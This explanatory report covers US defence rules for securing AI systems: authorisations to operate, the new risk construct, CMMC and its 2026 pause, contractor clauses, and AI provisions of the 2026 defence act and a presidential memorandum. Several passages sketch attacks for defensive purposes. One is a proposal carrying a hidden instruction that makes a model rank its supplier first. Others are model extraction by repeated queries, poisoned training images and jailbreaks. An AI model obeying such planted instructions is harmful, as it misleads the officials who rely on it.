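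Different rules apply above the secret level. AI systems for missions that involve sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence that requires special access, must follow DoD and intelligence-community policies as applicable. The main intelligence-community policy, Intelligence Community Directive 503, has its own process for accepting risk, so a level 6 approval does not determine what an intelligence agency will require. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* also records an intelligence overlay to the control tables, approved in November 2023. Opening the overlay requires a DoD access card.

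### What a host's authorisation leaves untested

The Department of War plans to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial AI models through GenAI.mil, at all classification levels. No single host approval covers every level, so the platform needs suitable hosting at each one. Each new model also adds to the evidence that officials have to examine.

The host's authorisation is good evidence about what the host controls, such as who can log in, whether stored prompts are encrypted and whether the logs would show an unusual download. It provides almost no evidence about what a model does with the text it receives. For example, an officer might upload a supplier's proposal that contains a hidden instruction to rank that supplier first. The officer has permission to log in and the file contains no malicious code, so every infrastructure control could work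 properly while the model follows the instruction.

The Assess Only process is meant to deal with this gap. DoD wants the package to record where a model came from, how its developer trained it and how it performed in security tests. The supplier of a commercial model may disclose little about the training data, in which case the official has to rely more on tests of the model's behaviour. DoD offers its programmes AI scanning tools but does not consider them a replacement for the scanners that check the host.

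DoD's May 2026 agreements for AI on classified networks extend the problem to more sensitive information. A closed network keeps most outsiders from querying a model directly, but hostile text can still arrive in the captured documents and intercepted messages that analysts read every day. Before an official approves a model for that work, the package should contain prompt-injection tests that use the kinds of documents the analysts will load.

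### The announced replacement for the RMF

In September 2025, DoD announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC) as the successor to the Risk Management Framework (RMF). Officials argued that the RMF depended too much on static checklists and manual work. *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart from the DoD chief information officer, divides the work into five phases and matches them to the seven RMF steps.

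| CSRMC phase | RMF steps | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | Form the team and choose security requirements |
| Build | Implement | Build the system and start sending data to the monitoring service |
| Test | Assess | Validate and stress-test the system, with penetration tests if the risk is high |
| Onboard | Authorise | Review risk, check critical controls and connect the system fully or partly |
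| Operations | Monitor | Follow live dashboards and disconnect the system if the risk is too high |

This chart places initial operating capability, the point at which a system's first users can rely on it, in the build phase, two phases before the authorise step. That appears to conflict with Instruction 8510.01, under which no system may begin operating without authorisation. An official could permit the earlier use by issuing an ATO with conditions, but the chart does not show how its timing fits with the instruction.

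The construct also has ten principles, which the chief information officer calls tenets. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* gives a sentence on each:

| Tenet | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automation | Streamline the process and reduce human error |
| Critical controls | Adhere to an identified set of important safeguards and plan for recovery |
| Continuous monitoring, control and ATO | See threats, flaws and compliance gaps in real time |
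| DevSecOps | Build security checks into continuous software development |
| Cyber survivability | Withstand attacks, disruptions and data breaches |
| Training | Train RMF practitioners according to their roles |
| Enterprise services and inheritance | Share controls and policies across systems |
| Operationalisation | Detect threats and respond to incidents |
| Reciprocity | Accept other organisations' assessments |
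| Cybersecurity assessments | Test against realistic threats and relate the results to the mission |

Much of this is already in the 2022 instruction, which calls for automated assessments, continuous monitoring, shared controls, trained officials and reciprocity. In Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, Georgianna Shea, a technologist at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly thought the construct looked like "a rearranging of current processes under a new name". She wanted measurable survivability targets in the build phase.

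Her criticism seems fair for AI in particular, since neither the phases nor the tenets mention it. The construct could still help if real-time monitoring replaced paperwork that people prepare every few years. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, told GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval process. That thinking works especially badly for a model that changes every month.

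The construct does not appear to have legally replaced the instruction. AFCEA reported that the construct's initial release consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan. When DoD replaced the 2014 version of Instruction 8510.01, the new version expressly cancelled the old one. CSIAC recorded no comparable change in its log of DoD cybersecurity policies up to 3 August 2026. The log may be incomplete, since CSIAC added one federal statute only after a user pointed out that it was missing.

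A project team should therefore keep following Instruction 8510.01 unless its authorising official can identify a signed document that replaces it. Teams can still organise their work by the CSRMC's phases, because these correspond to the RMF steps. A supplier's offer of "CSRMC compliance" in place of an RMF package has no clear legal meaning yet.

### Continuous authorisation and the monitoring provider

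Under a continuous ATO, an organisation keeps its authorisation by showing that it can manage risk continuously, so it less often needs to prepare a new case for a release. DoD requires three competencies for this, including continuous monitoring and active cyber defence. In May 2024 it published evaluation criteria for teams that use DevSecOps, which builds security checks into continuous software development.

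This arrangement should suit AI, because a team could test and release each retrained model through the same automated process. But in July 2025 DoD was still working out the criteria for AI systems. It also expected to need standards for how often to monitor a model and how far its performance may fall. Without them, a dashboard could show that every server is patched while a model that detects trucks misses more of them each week.

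The CSRMC would give a larger role to the cybersecurity service provider, an organisation that monitors and defends a system for its owner. Under the DoD CIO chart, the provider joins the design team, reviews the risk before connection and has a watch officer who can decide to disconnect a dangerous system. Shea warned that disconnecting a system could remove a critical capability at a key moment. The imagery analysts could go back to sorting frames by hand, but a unit that depends on AI to detect incoming missiles would need an agreed fallback before it gave anyone the power to disconnect the system.

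A DoD memorandum of July 2026 covers which systems need a provider. Owners of cloud systems should also check whether older instructions remain in force. CSIAC lists a 2024 memorandum on security services for cloud offerings that expired in February 2025. DoD revived it five months later, but only until 27 February 2026. A contract that cites such a memorandum should state what happens when it lapses.

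For an AI system, the contract or service agreement also has to specify what the provider will monitor. A provider that sees only network traffic might notice someone copying the model's weights, but without the model's query logs it would probably miss someone slowly sending ordinary-looking queries to try to train a substitute model.

### How military systems have fared under attack

An ATO records a decision to accept risk, so it does not guarantee that a system will survive an attack. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the defence contractor Sigma Defense, told AFCEA that a system can have an ATO and be insecure, or be very secure without one. Tests in which people try to break in are therefore better evidence of security than a count of ATOs.

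In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, found that operational testers routinely discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities in weapons under development. According to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018), the testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and operated largely undetected, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Programme officials had believed that their systems were secure. The result shows how unreliable such confidence can be, but it gives no failure rate for systems with a full authorisation to operate (ATO), because the weapons tested were still in development.

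Tests with working military commands give more direct evidence of whether authorisation keeps attackers out. According to MeriTalk, DOT&E's report for the 2018 fiscal year drew on 50 cybersecurity assessments with commands and services and nearly 70 other test events. Red teams, the testers who play the attacker, sometimes found it harder to get in than before, but DOT&E concluded that DoD missions and systems remained at risk and that defences were not improving faster than adversaries' abilities. DoD already required authorisation for its operational systems then, so the requirement had not been enough to keep attackers out.

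The same office complained that realistic demonstrations of fighting through a cyberattack had not become routine, although the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had ordered them in 2011. In a later report, covered by Breaking Defense (2022), the office blamed many problems on unrealistic threat testing and under-resourced programme offices. A check that only confirms whether a control exists would not reveal either of these shortcomings. The office also urged DoD to focus more on the people who defend its networks.

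GAO assessed 21 DoD IT programmes for its 2024 report, including a healthcare portal and several personnel systems. Defense One's *Several Pentagon IT programs still lack a cyber strategy, watchdog finds* (2024) noted that GAO had found six business programmes without approved cyber strategies a year earlier, and that drafts were still awaiting approval. GAO audited plans, so its findings do not show whether an attacker could have broken into any of the systems.

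More recent public evidence is thin. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) covers the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the collection of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the architecture could keep working under cyberattack, and it repeated recommendations from its two previous annual reports. If DoD lacks this evidence for its main cyber command, it would be unwise to assume that ordinary AI projects have it.

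The shortage could get worse. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce and eliminate functions that the law does not require (GAO, 2026). GAO found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) noted that this affects oversight of programmes on a faster route to fielding, which are growing in number.

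DOT&E is also still developing its ability to assess AI, according to a budget text on the contracting site HigherGov. The budget is meant to help buy tools for red teams that imitate advanced attackers during exercises. For now, an authorising official who wants a hostile test of a particular model should ask for it early, because the programme may have to find and pay the testers itself.

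## What defence contractors must secure, and how compliance is checked

An authorisation to operate covers a system that DoD runs or that a company runs on its behalf. Contractors also keep military information on their own office networks, file stores and training clusters, and an authorising official usually doesn't review the security of these. Contractors' duties to secure them come from contract clauses, and since July 2026 DoD has relied mainly on contractors to assess their own compliance.

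### The clauses in the contract

The basic safeguarding clause applies to federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract. A delivery schedule for the imagery model would qualify. The clause contains 15 requirements, such as limiting access to authorised users. According to the legal blog MSLaw, the clause was renumbered from FAR 52.204-21 to FAR 52.240-93 in an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. This makes it easy to miss in new contracts, because new solicitations have used the new number since 1 February 2026.

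DFARS 252.204-7012 protects more sensitive material, called covered defense information. This is mostly CUI that DoD supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects, develops or stores while performing it. The current text is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* (2026), an order that changes standard clauses without waiting for a formal rule. A contractor's own unclassified systems must meet NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 if they hold covered defense information. If the contractor runs a cloud service for DoD, a separate cloud clause applies instead.

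SP 800-171 sets a minimum. A contractor must add measures if it reasonably determines that the information needs them, in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of loss or tampering. A company that holds a military model's weights might have to do more than SP 800-171 requires, for instance if it knew that a foreign intelligence service wanted the weights. The duty is vague, so a buyer who wants a particular safeguard, such as two-person approval for exporting the weights, should write it into the contract.

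The contractor must report a cyber incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it. It must also look for compromised information, send any malicious software it isolates to DoD's Cyber Crime Center, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case DoD requests them. Reporting requires a DoD-approved digital certificate, which a company should obtain in advance. DoD does not treat a report by itself as evidence of inadequate security.

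These duties pass down the supply chain. If the imagery contractor hires a firm to label controlled pictures, it must include the clause unchanged in the subcontract. The labelling firm reports incidents directly to DoD and gives the contractor the incident number. A firm that labels only public photographs would normally not need the clause.

If a programme office has set a CMMC level, the CMMC clause (DFARS 252.204-7021) bars the contracting officer from awarding the contract until DoD's supplier database shows that the company has a current status at that level or higher. Every system that will handle the contract's information needs a status, including an AI developer's separate training cluster if it will handle that information.

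DoD omits both DFARS clauses from contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. A military office that buys a standard AI product may therefore have a contract with neither clause, so it should check which cloud requirements apply before anyone loads controlled information into the product.

### When AI data and weights count as controlled information

The 7012 clause does not mention AI, but its definitions are broad enough to cover much of what an AI project produces. They include technical information with a military or space application if DoD restricts its access or distribution. Data sets, source code and executable code are among the examples of technical information. Anything lawfully public without restrictions is outside the definition. For AI work, that leads to roughly these results:

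| Item | Probably controlled | Probably not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Marked drone imagery from DoD | Public photographs of trucks |
| Prompts | A question with a controlled report pasted in | A general programming question |
| Logs | Stored copies of controlled prompts or answers | Error codes and response times |
| Outputs | A summary of a controlled report | A summary of a public news story |
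| Weights | A military model whose distribution DoD restricts | An unmodified copy of a public model |

Model weights are the hardest item to categorize. They resemble both a data set and part of a program, so the weights of a model that a contractor trained to find military vehicles fit the definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI) well if DoD limits who may have them. The argument is weaker for a public model fine-tuned on a few controlled documents, though such a model may repeat passages from them. It is sensible to protect the weights as CUI until the contracting officer decides otherwise, because a company cannot recall a file it has shared.

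Unmarked information can still be covered, because the definition includes information that the contractor develops for the contract. Harper found that companies had complained to DoD about inconsistent marking and asked for standard guidance on common types of data. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office called uncertainty about CUI the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses, according to the compliance software company Secureframe (2026). The problem is worse for AI developers because a training set can combine thousands of files from several offices, and a single controlled file brings the system that stores them under the clause.

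### Sending controlled information to an outside model

If an engineer at the imagery contractor pastes a controlled mission report into a public chatbot to get a summary, the chatbot's supplier will have covered defense information in its cloud. The contractor should have made sure beforehand that the service met requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal cloud approval programme, and that the supplier would help with incident reports, evidence and damage assessments. An ordinary consumer account is unlikely to include those commitments, so the contractor has probably breached its contract even if nobody else reads the report.

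The contractor should also treat the upload as a possible cyber incident, because the definition covers actions over a network that compromise information, which can include accidental disclosure. If the security team discovers the upload at 9 a.m. on Monday, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it. Deleting the conversation could destroy evidence the contractor needs, and the supplier may still have copies in its backups.

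A contractor can avoid this by running a model on its own servers, which must then meet SP 800-171, or by buying a service with the right security and contract terms. Either way, it should review its CMMC status, which remains current only if the company's compliance has not changed. A new AI assistant with access to controlled files can change that compliance.

### The 110 requirements and the score

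SP 800-171 Revision 2 contains 110 requirements in 14 families. They cover ordinary security work such as controlling access, training staff, keeping logs, encrypting CUI and scanning for vulnerabilities. The company writes a system security plan that describes how it meets them. It can ask the DoD chief information officer to agree that a requirement does not apply or that another measure is equally effective.

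Federal regulation 32 CFR 170.24 sets out DoD's scoring method. A company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could cause. It loses 5 points for a gap that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI. The lowest possible score is -203, as Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes.

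Suppose the imagery contractor meets every requirement except three:

| Gap | Points |
|---|---|
| No regular vulnerability scans | -5 |
| Staff have more access than their jobs require | -3 |
| Screens do not lock when left unattended | -1 |
| **Score** | **110 - 9 = 101** |

The contractor's score of 101 is well above the 88 points needed for conditional Level 2 status, but the regulation generally lets a company postpone only 1-point gaps. The contractor therefore has to start scanning and reduce staff access before it can get any Level 2 status. It could then receive conditional status and have 180 days to fix the screen locks.

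The score measures how well a company protects controlled information, so it is useful evidence of the risk that someone will steal training data or weights. It shows little about the model itself, because none of the requirements involves testing a model's behaviour. A contractor with the maximum score of 110 could still deliver an imagery model trained on poisoned images. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act envisages an addition to CMMC that covers AI.

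### CMMC's levels and phases

Contractors had to implement SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, well before DoD made CMMC part of its contracts. The programme adds a way to check that they have done so. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) put it into the DFARS with effect from 10 November 2025. CMMC has three levels:

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
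| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs protection from the most capable attackers | The same 110 plus 24 enhanced requirements | The government, every three years |

At every level, a company official also has to affirm each year that the company still complies. A Level 2 self-assessment normally lasts three years, but it lapses if the official misses an annual affirmation.

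DoD planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors for Level 2 a year later. Phase 3 was to add Level 3, and Phase 4 was to begin the full programme in November 2028.

Until 9 November 2028, programme offices decide whether a contract needs a CMMC level. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* points out that they can therefore require self-assessments now. From 10 November 2028, the CMMC clause goes into every contract in which the company's systems will handle federal contract information or CUI, except purchases of off-the-shelf items.

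### What DoD suspended and what stayed in force

On 13 July 2026 the DoD chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended the move to CMMC Phase 2 and later CMMC milestones in Memorandum 26-P-1023. Byte Back (2026) reports that Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, ordered staff in a companion memo the same day to remove requirements for outside assessments at Level 2 and government assessments at Level 3 from solicitations and contracts.

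Most of a contractor's duties stayed the same:

- The 7012 clause still applies, including SP 800-171 Revision 2, the cloud requirements, the 72-hour deadline and the duty to pass the clause to subcontractors.
- Programme offices may still require Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessments, with the annual affirmations.
- DoD still conducts government-led assessments of selected contractors against SP 800-171.

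The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), confirms all three. DoD is granting no CMMC waivers during the review, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so the pause does not excuse a company from a self-assessment.

Existing contracts may still include the suspended requirement for an outside assessment. Under the July class deviation, contracting officers had to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable, but could wait until the next option period or scheduled administrative change to modify an existing contract. A contractor still subject to the requirement should ask for the modification in writing.

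The July deviation had already made the pause in CMMC Phase 2 binding on contracting officers. *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (Washington Technology, 2026) attributes this to a memo of 3 September, but Hive Systems found that Revision 3, apparently the September document, left the CMMC section unchanged. The article is still right that DoD would need a more involved process to reverse a class deviation than to lift a simple suspension.

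### The arguments over the pause

DoD mainly argued that the cost of CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work and delaying new capabilities. Regulatory Oversight (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. That could easily exceed the value of an AI start-up's first defence contract. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the total cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion.

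Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, reported that DoD also attributed the pause to a shortage of assessors. DefenseScoop reported that contractors had been hurrying to book assessments before the November deadline. A company with good security might still have lost work because it could not find an assessor in time.

The pause removes only the cost of the outside check, which weakens the cost argument for it. DoD asked companies for their views in July, and its internal summaries cover 997 responses, including 509 from the defence industry. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on an investigation by Federal News Network, reports that respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Some also mentioned assessment fees. Companies still have to pay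 for most of the other items because SP 800-171 remains in force.

The shortage of assessors is a better reason for delay, but it would also have justified starting with fewer contracts. Assessors asked how DoD would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies acknowledged this at a conference in September, saying, "This is still something that we need to resolve for." Assessors have a financial interest in the answer, but MITRE (2024) had argued two years earlier that in-person, independent audits were "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors carry out the 7012 clause.

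Davies said that DoD had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half favoured the pause and some reform. That shows support for changing the programme, but the companies that would have to pay for assessments had a strong reason to reply. The majority figure also combines two opinions, since a company can want clearer rules without wanting to abolish outside checks. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association quoted by Secureframe, wanted DoD "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements".

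Davies objected to CMMC on more fundamental grounds, arguing that it checks a company at one point in time when security needs continuous attention, and that it ignores the machinery on factory production lines. The first criticism applies strongly to AI developers, whose data, models and tools can change many times between assessments three years apart. But self-assessments have the same weakness, and no independent assessor checks most of them.

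### What the task force proposed

DoD gave a CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the programme. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the group had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems' account of that reporting, the quicker options were:

- more consistent guidance for assessors
- better marking of CUI
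- clearer explanations of which systems need protection

Other options would take longer. DoD could give companies credit for work done under other security frameworks, change the time they have to fix certain gaps, or move from Revision 2 of SP 800-171 to Revision 3. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a note from the accounting firm BDO, predicts changes in how DoD verifies compliance more than in what contractors must do, and most of these options fit that forecast.

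DoD does not appear to have adopted any of these options by early December 2026. Better marking would probably help AI developers most. A narrower Phase 2 could also work well if DoD kept outside assessments for companies that hold the material whose loss would do the most damage, including the weights of military models.

### Evidence of compliance and liability for false scores

The clearest recent evidence about self-assessment comes from LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, with two Navy contracts. In October 2021 it gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Government assessors scored it at -170 in 2024, which means it lost 280 of a possible 313 points. A company loses at most 5 points for each requirement it fails, so LOGZONE must have failed at least 56 of the 110.

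The case shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be, and that a wrong score can stay on record for years. An outside assessment before the contract would probably have caught a gap this large. But one company's case can't show how common such errors are, especially since DoD may choose to assess contractors it already suspects.

Industry surveys support this but are weaker evidence. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two August 2026 reports, from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which found contractors more confident of their compliance but less able to prove it. Both companies sell security products or services to contractors and benefit if their customers are worried. Surveys also measure what companies believe about their security, which can be unreliable, as LOGZONE's score shows.

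A company that reports a false score can be liable under the False Claims Act. The Act applies to a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can seek three times its loss plus penalties. The Department of Justice alleged that LOGZONE claimed payment on the Navy contracts although it had failed to implement required controls between May 2021 and March 2025. Some of those gaps could have led to significant exploitation of its system or theft of defence information, and each gap of that kind lowers a score by 5 points.

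LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. According to the IT security company Petronella Technology Group, exactly half of this was restitution, and LOGZONE did not admit liability. The case began with a government assessment, without a whistleblower or a reported breach, so a contractor can face a claim even if nothing has been stolen.

Such cases are still uncommon. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported cyber settlement of the fiscal year, more than eight months in. With outside assessments suspended, detection depends heavily on the assessments DoD chooses to conduct and on employees who come forward.

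AI contractors should take particular care with the annual affirmation. If the official who signs it knows that engineers regularly paste controlled reports into an unapproved chatbot, an affirmation of full compliance could become evidence of fraud. The company should stop the practice, report any incident and correct its score before the official signs. It might lose a contract because of the lower score, but the government would have much weaker grounds for a False Claims Act case if the score is accurate.

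## US laws and orders written for AI security

The rules above apply to AI because it is software, runs on a network or handles controlled information. Since December 2025, Congress, the president and DoD have added rules aimed at AI itself, but most of these only require officials to write something later. Apart from bans on certain foreign models, two documents bound DoD project teams directly in early December 2026: an instruction on software development that took effect in September and an older directive on autonomy in weapons. The main AI security sections of the 2026 defence act bind the Secretary of Defense, who has to turn them into policies and contract terms.

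### The software instruction in force since September

Instruction 8430.01, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. It covers nearly all DoD software, including in national security systems, but exempts research and early prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. Most of it concerns ordinary software, but one paragraph sets rules for developers who use AI to write code.

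Developers remain fully accountable for the security of AI-generated code. They must treat it as "unverified input" and put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Suppose a programmer on the imagery project uses an AI tool to write the code that prevents anyone from exporting the weights without a second person's approval. A person would have to approve the change because a mistake in that code could let one insider copy the model. A new layout for the analysts' screen probably would not need the same approval.

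Each DoD component designs its own review process, so two military services could define "critical" functions differently. Listing critical functions before programmers start using AI tools would help a project team, because it may be hard to tell afterwards which changes needed approval.

Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The record goes into the software's evidence package, along with the inventory of code components. If a coding model later turns out to have introduced the same flaw repeatedly, DoD can use these records to find the affected programs.

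Another rule lets staff enter non-public code, configuration files, schematics or documentation into a generative AI service only if the service resides on DoD systems and DoD has approved it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, linked this rule to officials' concerns about commercial AI tools leaking sensitive information. The contract for an approved service must bar the supplier from using government data or prompts to train public or outside models. DoD must also be able to audit how people use the service.

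The instruction is addressed to DoD's own organisations, so a contractor's engineers would need to check their contract to see whether it applies to them. The 7012 clause may already bind them in practice, because it restricts where a contractor may send controlled technical information, a type of CUI. DoD classes source code with a specific military application as controlled technical information.

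The instruction lets components use AI services for proprietary software development only if the supplier developed those services with the "AI cybersecurity requirements" defined in DoD's AI tailoring guide. The guide is now a condition for approving coding tools, but its controls are optional, so suppliers can't tell from it which ones they must have used. Until DoD clarifies this, a supplier should ask the authorising official for a list of the required controls.

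For AI in finished products, components must set their own measurable performance benchmarks, check performance against them before deployment and keep monitoring it in operation. The instruction also requires adversarial security testing of source code repositories, automated build systems and running applications, but it does not list models as a separate target. The imagery model could meet these requirements without being tested on disguised trucks, unless the team included them in the benchmarks.

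### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

The act became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections require DoD to produce the following:

| Section | Product | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | DoD-wide policy on AI security | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI that DoD acquires | None |
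| 1533 | Team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Standard framework for assessments | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

It is unclear whether DoD met the four deadlines that fell in 2026, because reports and updates to Congress do not have to be public and DoD keeps some of its cybersecurity guidance behind a login. The policy may not have been issued by the time of the September instruction, which bases its rule on approving AI coding tools on the 2025 tailoring guide and not on anything newer. A project team should ask its component's chief information officer for a signed policy before accepting a claim that a product is "compliant with section 1512".

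Section 1512 has the widest scope of the three. It covers the AI systems and applications DoD uses, as well as models for national defence, whether DoD built or bought them. In the text archived by AGORA, the policy must address these threats:

- saved model files that carry hidden code
- tampering with a model
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, in which an attacker trains a substitute on the model's answers
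- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- attacks through the supply chain

The list in section 1512 does not name evasion or poisoning. DoD can still cover them, because the list is not exhaustive and the policy must also set standards for testing systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts under section 1512, but those words appear in section 1513 of the statute, so the statute is the safer source for drafting compliance documents.

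The August report must cover AI software that staff use without permission as well as approved products, including models from foreign countries of concern. DoD must also identify gaps in its defences and consider whether commercial tools that monitor AI while it runs could help fill them. If Congress publishes the report, it could be the best evidence so far of how well DoD protects its AI.

### Section 1513 and the suspension of CMMC

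Section 1513 matters most to suppliers. Its security framework covers AI systems that DoD acquires and their source code, weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. DoD must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow it.

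The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of a national security system. That would require much more of a developer whose unclassified training network now has to meet only the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Congress told DoD to give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems that may interest attackers most. The imagery model might not count as highly capable because it is small and does one job, but an adversary would gain a lot by stealing it. DoD could justify strict protection anyway, because the text archived by AGORA also ties security to the harm that theft or tampering would cause.

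Requirements must also fit the work each company does. The imagery system's builder would mostly have to protect the training data and weights, while a cloud provider with its own DoD agreement would have storage and hosting duties.

Congress wanted DoD to build the framework as an extension of existing programmes, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". The July 2026 suspension of CMMC does not remove DoD's duty under section 1513, because a memorandum from the department's chief information officer cannot suspend a statute. DoD can also write a DFARS clause that does not depend on CMMC.

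For now, the suspension removes the means of checking compliance. The statute's strictest tier most resembles CMMC Level 3, whose government assessments DoD has told its buyers to remove from contracts. If DoD attached AI requirements to CMMC today, most suppliers would assess themselves. Self-assessment is a poor way to check protection against a foreign intelligence service, because a company may not know that its defenses have already failed.

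Even without the suspension, CMMC might not cover the weights of a commercial model, because they may be neither federal contract information nor CUI. Section 1513 covers them either way if DoD acquires the system and, unlike CMMC, has no exception for off-the-shelf products.

Suppliers may still wait a long time for the framework and the contract terms, because the section sets no deadline for either. It also requires DoD to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits. DoD suspended the next phase of CMMC largely because of cost, so it may well treat that instruction as a reason to keep the AI requirements light.

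### The team that will assess AI models

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) focuses more on whether AI works than on whether it is secure. It creates a team under DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with members from the military services, combatant commands and several central offices. The team must write standards for performance, documentation and testing. Security is one element of its framework, and the section names no specific attacks.

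DoD must assess every "major" AI system by January 2028. A system is major if a compromise would cause serious harm, at least 500 DoD users rely on it each year, and it supports military operations or other DoD functions. GenAI.mil easily has enough users. The imagery system would meet the harm and purpose tests, but DoD would not have to assess it under this section if only 60 analysts used it. A small unit can rely on a model for decisions that put lives at risk, so the number of users is a poor guide to military importance.

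The framework must include procedures for accepting assessments by other federal agencies, which could save suppliers from repeating tests. The team closes at the end of 2030, and DoD must name a successor six months earlier.

Some shorter provisions affect the same projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted services, and section 1507 stops the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams without a certification to Congress. Section 1507 may help prevent further cuts like those at DOT&E. Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Contractors would have to follow this guidance only if a contract or another rule required it.

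### The president's memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars" for AI in defence and intelligence:

- **Adoption** means giving staff the most advanced models without delay.
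- **Adaptation** means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers before building something new.
- **Assurance** means making AI reliable and controllable, testing it, and protecting its confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- **Accountability** means keeping commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and it forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

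The assurance pillar contains the requirement most likely to change contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that military personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements.

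A ban on unannounced changes would help security. If a supplier replaced a hosted model without notice, the old test results would no longer apply to the system in use, and the authorising official might not find out. The ban on disabling a system is harder to reconcile with security, because a supplier that discovers a serious flaw in a hosted model would normally want to turn it off at once. The contract should therefore name a government official who can approve an emergency shutdown at any hour.

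The memorandum also sets these security tasks:

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense | 3 September |
| Set policy for governing AI in national security systems | CNSS and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect leading US models | Defense, Energy, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
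| Write a joint strategy and guidance with baseline AI security practices | Defense, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense, through NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

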